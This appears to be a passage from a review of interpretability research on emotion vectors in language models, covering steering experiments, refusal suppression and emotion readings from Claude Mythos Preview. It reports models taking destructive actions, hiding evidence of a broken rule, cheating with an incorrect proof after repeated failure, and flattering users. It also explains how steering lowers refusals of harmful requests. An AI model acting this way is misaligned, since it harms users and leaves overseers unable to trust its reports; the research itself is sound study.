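Tagliabue and colleagues compared directions of equal size in a series of choices between two buttons, one of which did something destructive. They used a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, which they had first trained not to deny having feelings. On four comparisons, the model chose the destructive button this often:

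| Direction added | Destructive choices |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1% |
| Random | 8–19% |
| Fear | 3–16% |
| Sadness | 10–61% |
| Pain | 75–94% |

The researchers later tried 100 more random directions, and at most five of them matched pain on any one comparison. Sadness came closest to pain when the other button did nothing. In a 72-billion-parameter model, sadness had about as much effect as pain on the one such choice tested (54% against 51%). Fear had no more effect than a random direction in the smaller model.

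The directions clearly have different effects, but their different baselines may exaggerate the contrast between pain and fear. The baseline for pain included sentences about fear, so adding the pain direction probably also pushes the model slightly away from fear.

The choices also aren't evidence of a desire to do damage. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the destructive button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It never called the destructive button better and the harmless one worse.

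The researchers also offered the model a destructive button, without adding any vector, in 140 conversations where a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed it. The model chose the button in none of 560 trials. Insults raise the reading on the pain direction, but that rise was not enough to produce this extreme behaviour, so we may learn little from steering about what a hostile message does by itself.

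### An explanation through individual words

Steering can also change behaviour without changing how a model judges an event. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) added directions for valence and arousal to Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. The arousal direction had more consistent effects than the valence direction. On a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 86.5% of the time without steering, 59.5% with arousal raised and 93.5% with it lowered by the same amount. Random directions hardly changed the refusal rate.

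Sun and colleagues explain this by the words that begin a refusal, an account they call lexical mediation. In Llama, 77% of refusals contained "I can't" near the start, and no compliant answer did. The directions that make such words more likely point towards low valence and low arousal, while those for words such as "Here" and "Yes" point towards higher valence. Raising arousal therefore makes refusal words less likely, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening.

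To test it, they identified 21 tokens (words or word fragments) typical of refusing or complying and fixed their scores at their starting values throughout each answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, whereas fixing 21 random tokens had no effect. Refusal evidently depends on these tokens, but it is less clear that steering works only through them. With the scores fixed, lowering arousal slightly still raised refusals from 26% to 44%, a larger increase than without fixing (from 86.5% to 90%). The fixed scores may already have included some of the effect of steering, and the researchers don't rule out other mechanisms.

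The same explanation could apply to the responsibility experiment, where the outcome was a single emotion word. Adding other-agency might directly make the word "anger" more likely. The failure in late layers counts against the simplest version of this idea, because directly making a word more likely should still work close to the output.

Valence and arousal don't identify the source, so the changes they produce are not evidence for a source-based code. It is also hard to predict an emotion vector's effect from just one of its properties. Lowering arousal made Llama less likely to agree with a user's political opinions (agreement fell from 78% to 61%), while adding "calm", which is low in arousal, made Claude more inclined to flatter users. These results may not conflict, because "calm" is also pleasant and the two tests of agreement are quite different.

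### How much steering a model can take

Strong steering breaks the model's output. In the refusal tests of Sun and colleagues, fewer than 2% of Llama's answers were incoherent or otherwise abnormal at strengths up to 0.2. At 0.45, that rose to 29–71% for arousal and 84–94% for negative valence. Their most dramatic result, a fall in refusals from 87% to 5%, also came at 0.45, so some of the missing refusals may be abnormal answers. The Qwen3 models needed strengths about seven times as large for comparable effects, so a strength that barely affects one model can break another's output.

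The range of usable doses can be narrow. In the button experiment, half the chosen dose left most choices nearly unchanged, while one and a half times the dose made them depend on which button was listed first. At the chosen dose, the 32B model answered factual questions as accurately as before (138 of 200 correct, against 137), but the 72B model's accuracy on simple two-option questions dropped from 100% to 76.5%. A study that steers the source should therefore report results at several doses and check at each one that the model still understands who did what.

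### Swapping the source and the emotion separately

The crossed set of messages described earlier would allow a proper two-way test. Researchers would build a source vector by averaging the messages about trouble the user caused and subtracting the average for trouble caused by circumstances. Each source appears equally often with each emotion, so any simple emotion part would cancel. An emotion vector, such as anger minus sadness, would average over all four sources, so the source part would cancel too.

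They would then need new messages that leave the source open, such as "Your finished work is gone." In one half of the experiment, they would add the source vector and read the emotion in later layers. In the other half, they would add the emotion vector and read the source. They should also ask the model what the assistant would feel and who was responsible, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other. There are four possible outcomes:

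| Adding a source changes the emotion | Adding an emotion changes the source | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model builds the emotion on the source |
| No | Yes | The model finds a source to fit the emotion |
| Yes | Yes | Each influences the other, or the vectors still overlap |
| No | No | The model treats them as separate facts |

The second outcome would be closest to Russell's account, although he starts from pleasure and arousal rather than a fully formed emotion such as anger.

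Even a small overlap between the source and emotion vectors could make one appear to affect the other when it doesn't. If they have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding five units of one raises the reading on the other by 5 × 0.2 = 1 before the model does any further processing. Researchers can remove this direct effect by making the two vectors perpendicular at the layer where they add them. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the answers, and adding a vector for unpleasantness would show how much any bad news changes them.

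Patching could confirm the result without relying on averaged vectors. The messages "I have set your deletion for tonight" and "A power surge has set your deletion for tonight" differ only in the source. Researchers could copy the activation from the word "I" to the word "surge" in an early layer, then measure which emotion the model represents just before the reply. To change the emotion instead of the source, they could copy activations between two messages from the same user that express different emotions, then check whether the model still represents the user as the cause.

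Appraisal theory also predicts that changing the source from the user to the assistant will turn anger into guilt, and that changing it to circumstances will weaken anger. Fear should change much less, as it did among Ellsworth and Smith's students. If fear changed as much as anger, the source vector would probably be altering something more general than blame.

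## Readings from a deployed model: emotions or situations?

Steering can show that an emotion vector changes behaviour, but not whether it does so because it represents an emotion or because it carries information about the situations in which people feel it. Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, raised this problem for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes emotion readings taken while the model misbehaved, answered questions about itself and responded to upset users.

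### Two explanations for the same readings

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes two hypotheses that could explain the readings. The first is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that affect its behaviour much as emotions affect people's. The "desperate" vector would then activate when desperation makes sense and push the model towards extreme measures.

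According to the second explanation, the model represents its situation: how constrained it is, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many options it has, whether it can undo the consequences, and how persistently it is pursuing a goal. It then behaves the way agents in similar situations do in its training text. On this view, the emotion vectors activate because people describe these situations in emotional words, but emotion does not cause the model's behavior.

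Both hypotheses fit most of the published experiments, because a vector averaged from stories also captures whatever usually accompanies the emotion.

#### Different situations with the same fear reading

An emotion reading is a projection, which reduces a whole activation to one number. Suppose that an activation has three coordinates: how much danger there is, what causes it (positive for a person, negative for circumstances), and whether anyone is watching (positive for yes, negative for no). Let the fear vector be (1, 0, 0) and the anger vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). To get a reading, we multiply the matching coordinates and add the results:

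| Situation | Activation | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user threatens to erase the assistant, and nobody is watching | (3, 4, −2) | 3 | 5.0 |
| A storm is flooding the servers, and nobody is watching | (3, −4, −2) | 3 | −1.4 |
| A user threatens to erase the assistant while engineers watch | (3, 4, 2) | 3 | 5.0 |

The fear reading is the same for all three situations. The anger reading separates the storm from the threats, but neither reading shows whether anyone is watching. Another emotion vector would show this only if its third coordinate were nonzero.

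Peiris argues that the 171 real vectors have the same limitation, because they miss anything at right angles to all of them. Subtracting the mean over all emotions makes the vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. If an activation had 5,000 numbers (an invented figure), the vectors would miss at least 4,830 dimensions, though those dimensions might not contain anything that matters for behaviour.

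In one published measurement, according to Peiris, Anthropic found a feature for unsafe and risky code whose ten nearest emotion vectors were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, with cosine similarities of about 0.13. Random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1 ÷ √5,000 ≈ 0.014, so the overlap is probably not chance. But each vector accounts for only about 0.13² ≈ 1.7% of the feature's squared length, and we can't add up the ten shares because neighbouring emotion vectors overlap. It would be more useful to know how much of the feature's squared length lies within the space spanned by all 171 emotion vectors.

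### The source as one part of the situation

Peiris's list of five properties does not include who caused the trouble, although it would fit easily. The source-first claim is therefore narrower than her second hypothesis. If a model organised events mainly by how many options remain, her hypothesis would be right and the source-first claim would be wrong. Evidence that emotion vectors miss something important would not show that they miss the source.

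The source-first claim is also compatible with functional emotions. A model could group events by source, derive an emotion from the source and other facts, and then act on that emotion. Appraisal theorists would expect something like this, and they might reject the choice between emotions and situations, since having few options resembles an appraisal of low power and being constrained resembles one of an obstacle. Ellsworth regards appraisals as parts of the emotion, so on her view a model that represents a blocked goal and no way out may already represent much of desperation.

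### Evidence from misbehaviour

Anthropic studied several kinds of misbehaviour with emotion vectors and with features that sparse autoencoders learn without a list of emotions. Peiris points out that it did not report both tools for every kind:

| Kind of episode | Emotion vectors | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions during a task | Reported | Reported |
| Covering up a broken rule | Not reported | Reported |
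| Repeated failure followed by cheating | Reported | Not reported |

For destructive actions, Peiris relies on steering results. The model deliberated more and did less damage when steered with a vector for either paranoia, an emotional state, or perfectionism, a personality trait. She infers that both vectors make the model treat the situation as risky. That is plausible, but the vectors could also produce the same caution through separate mechanisms.

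In the episodes of repeated failure, the "desperate" reading rose while the model was stuck and fell once it found a way forward, even an illegitimate one. In one task, the model was given the job of finding a proof that did not exist. The "desperate" reading rose during honest attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then increased as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this hard to reconcile with functional emotions, because the model had achieved nothing.

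This argument seems weak. People are often satisfied with mistaken proofs, because emotions depend on how a person judges an event, whether or not the judgement is correct. The episode would count against functional emotions if the model had represented the proof as worthless while the "satisfied" reading was high, but there is no evidence on whether it did.

The contrast between these two kinds of episode gives Peiris a better argument. Unpleasant emotions seem to prevent destructive actions, yet desperation precedes cheating. Someone who believes in functional emotions could answer that different unpleasant emotions have different effects, as desperation and sadness did in the blackmail test. Peiris anticipates this answer and objects that it makes the functional-emotions hypothesis hard to falsify. But her own hypothesis has the same weakness unless researchers specify the situations in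 advance, since almost any behaviour fits some situation.

### Running both tools on the same episodes

Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the cover-ups. If the features for concealment and strategic manipulation are strongly active while the emotion readings stay flat, the emotion vectors don't capture what matters for this behaviour. If the emotion readings rise and fall with the features, she would accept the emotional interpretation.

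One cover-up is particularly suitable because it has two phases, in which the model first built a workaround and then hid the evidence. A third tool, which describes activations in words, produced the phrase "escalating excitement" for the first phase but only strategic descriptions for the second. Peiris expects emotion readings to persist through both phases if the model has functional emotions, and to disappear in the second if it represents situations.

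She also suggests applying the learned features to the episodes of repeated failure. If features for cheating became active before "desperate" rose, or at the same time, she would conclude that desperation accompanies the cheating but doesn't cause it.

The test is more useful for challenging the emotional interpretation than for confirming it. Her second hypothesis also predicts that emotion readings will follow the features wherever a situation is strongly associated with emotional language. Flat readings would be more informative, though the model could still have functional emotions that weren't involved in the cover-up. Timing is ambiguous too, because a plan to cheat could form before the desperation that makes the model carry it out.

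It is unclear whether anyone has run the test since April 2026. In the system card, Anthropic did apply both tools to the model's answers about its own circumstances. It looked for active features in answers with high readings for unpleasant emotions, and found some related to performance, fake smiles and hidden struggles. It concluded that these probably just reflected the text, since they appeared where the model was writing about performing emotions. By choosing answers with high emotion readings, Anthropic also excluded the case that interests Peiris most, in which the features are active but the emotion vectors are not.

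These comparisons would test the source-first claim only if researchers also labelled who or what caused the trouble. A model that keeps failing might represent the cause as a broken task, its own mistake or an unreasonable user, and the "desperate" reading could be the same for all three.

### Questions about the model's own circumstances

The largest published set of readings from Mythos Preview concerns the model's circumstances, not misbehaviour. Anthropic generated 450 questions on nine subjects, including shutdown, memory and the lack of legal rights. It took readings at the token just before each reply and subtracted the average for simple factual questions. It then grouped the emotions into sadness, tranquillity, urgency, joy, anger and fear, and compared the results with readings for messages from mildly distressed users.

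In most earlier models, messages from distressed users and questions about the model itself gave similar readings, with more sadness and less joy than factual questions. Mythos Preview was the exception, with a clearly higher sadness reading for distressed users than for questions about itself.

That difference could have arisen because Mythos Preview responded more negatively to distressed users, so Anthropic added a comparison with demanding tasks. In Mythos Preview, joy was about as high for questions about its circumstances as for these tasks, while in the other models it was notably lower for the questions. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview represents its own circumstances less negatively than the other models do, which is reasonable if the demanding tasks affect all the models similarly.

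The wording of the questions made little difference. When Anthropic reworded 90 of them positively, for instance by asking whether the model finds anything meaningful in people choosing to talk to it, sadness fell from 0.014 to 0.007 and joy rose from −0.004 to 0. The gaps between questions about the model and messages from distressed users were about six times as large as these changes for sadness (0.043) and seven times as large for joy (0.028).

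The readings are weak evidence about the effect of the source (who or what caused an event), because the two sets of messages differ in who is affected, what has happened and how emotional the language is. The nine subjects offer a slightly better comparison, since people are responsible for a model's lack of legal rights, while the end of a conversation is closer to a circumstance. Anthropic found no subject that was distinctly more positive or negative than the others. But changing the source should mainly replace one unpleasant emotion with another, such as sadness with anger, which a comparison of pleasantness would miss.

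The readings can also reflect an emotion that the model only mentions. In one answer, Mythos Preview described something that worked like resistance and was "not distress exactly". A language model used as a judge rated the answer low in negative emotion, but the reading for depression-related concepts was two standard deviations above average. Across all the answers, the readings and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.18 to 0.46.

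#### Later models

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reported similar measurements for 41 interview questions. This time it used user distress as the zero point. In every model tested, the questions produced less sadness, fear, anger and urgency, and more joy and tranquillity, than user distress did, so Mythos Preview's pattern was no longer exceptional. Anthropic used a different and much smaller set of questions, so the change may be due as much to the questions as to the models.

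Context also affected these readings, which became more positive when an opening line said that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Anthropic warns that the vectors respond to surface wording and context, and that comparing two kinds of prompt within one model is safer than comparing the size of readings between models.

It also measured the emotion readings for each sentence in Mythos 5's answers. Sentences about not remembering past conversations were 8.5 times as common among the 5% with the highest sadness readings as among all sentences. No one is obviously to blame for this loss, so the result fits the usual link between sadness and circumstances. It would also fit a vector that responds to any loss, whoever caused it, or just to words about forgetting.

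Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) have no separate section on emotion readings for such questions. In the July card, Anthropic says that, for questions about welfare, it is uncertain how reliable methods based on a model's internals are and how to interpret them.

### The case for emotion concepts and a psychological critique

Sofroniew and colleagues have good reasons for linking their vectors to emotion concepts. The vectors respond to unrelated events and different characters, roughly match human ratings and affect the model's behaviour. Each vector also averages over many topics, so it can't represent one particular kind of event, such as a missed deadline. But the vector for desperation could still represent something that most desperate characters share, such as having no way out, which is the possibility Peiris has in mind.

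In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) assess the same research. They argue that the functions of emotions are to interpret a situation in light of its context and to reorganise how a person processes information and acts. On their account, emotions do not require physical arousal or conscious feeling.

They see partial support for the first function. Claude appears to evaluate the features of a conversation somewhat as people appraise events. They list whether an event was "caused by oneself or another" among the appraisals that produce different emotions. But they doubt that a consistent vector for fear is evidence of an emotional state. In people, brain activity varies widely between instances of the same emotion, and a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies did not find a distinct, consistently active region for each emotion. They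 think the vectors are better described as abstract representations of what emotion words mean.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Sofroniew and colleagues also describe the vectors as representations of concepts and do not claim that Claude feels anything. The consistency may also come from the method, because averaging many fear stories hides any differences between them, including the variability that Goldenberg and Gross expect.

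They are more doubtful about the second function. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, whereas Claude performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token. They conclude that Claude's emotion representations affect its output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

Part of this is an empirical question that the original experiments did not address. The sequence of steps is fixed, but how much attention a model gives each earlier word depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow that attention. A model can also take longer over a decision by writing more reasoning first. Peiris reports that steering Mythos Preview with emotion vectors changed how much it deliberated before acting. This is close to the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross ask for, although unpleasant emotions made the model deliberate more, while fear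 makes people decide faster. The personality vectors had a similar effect, so the change is not specific to emotions.

### Separating causes in ordinary use

Readings from a model in use can show whether a vector responds outside the stories used to produce it, and when in an episode it rises. They can also refute a strong claim, such as that the anger vector responds only when someone is to blame. A high reading in a conversation where nobody is to blame would do so. But they can't show how much of a response is due to who caused the event and how much to the emotion, because the two tend to occur together in ordinary use.

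Anthropic found, for example, that repeated task failure, often accompanied by criticism from the user, was the only consistent cause of negative emotion in Mythos Preview's replies. It found the same main cause in Claude Opus 4.8. The trouble in such a conversation may come from a faulty task, the model's own mistakes and a hostile user all at once.

Researchers could look for conversations in which these causes occur separately, such as failures that a patient user forgives and criticism of work that was correct. They would need a lot of data, because only about 4% of Mythos Preview's conversations in training and use showed mild negative emotion. If a tenth of those involved failure without criticism (a figure assumed for illustration), every 10,000 conversations would yield only 40 to match with others for topic, length and wording. Anthropic could try this with its own records, but outside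 researchers can't, because they have no access to the activations.
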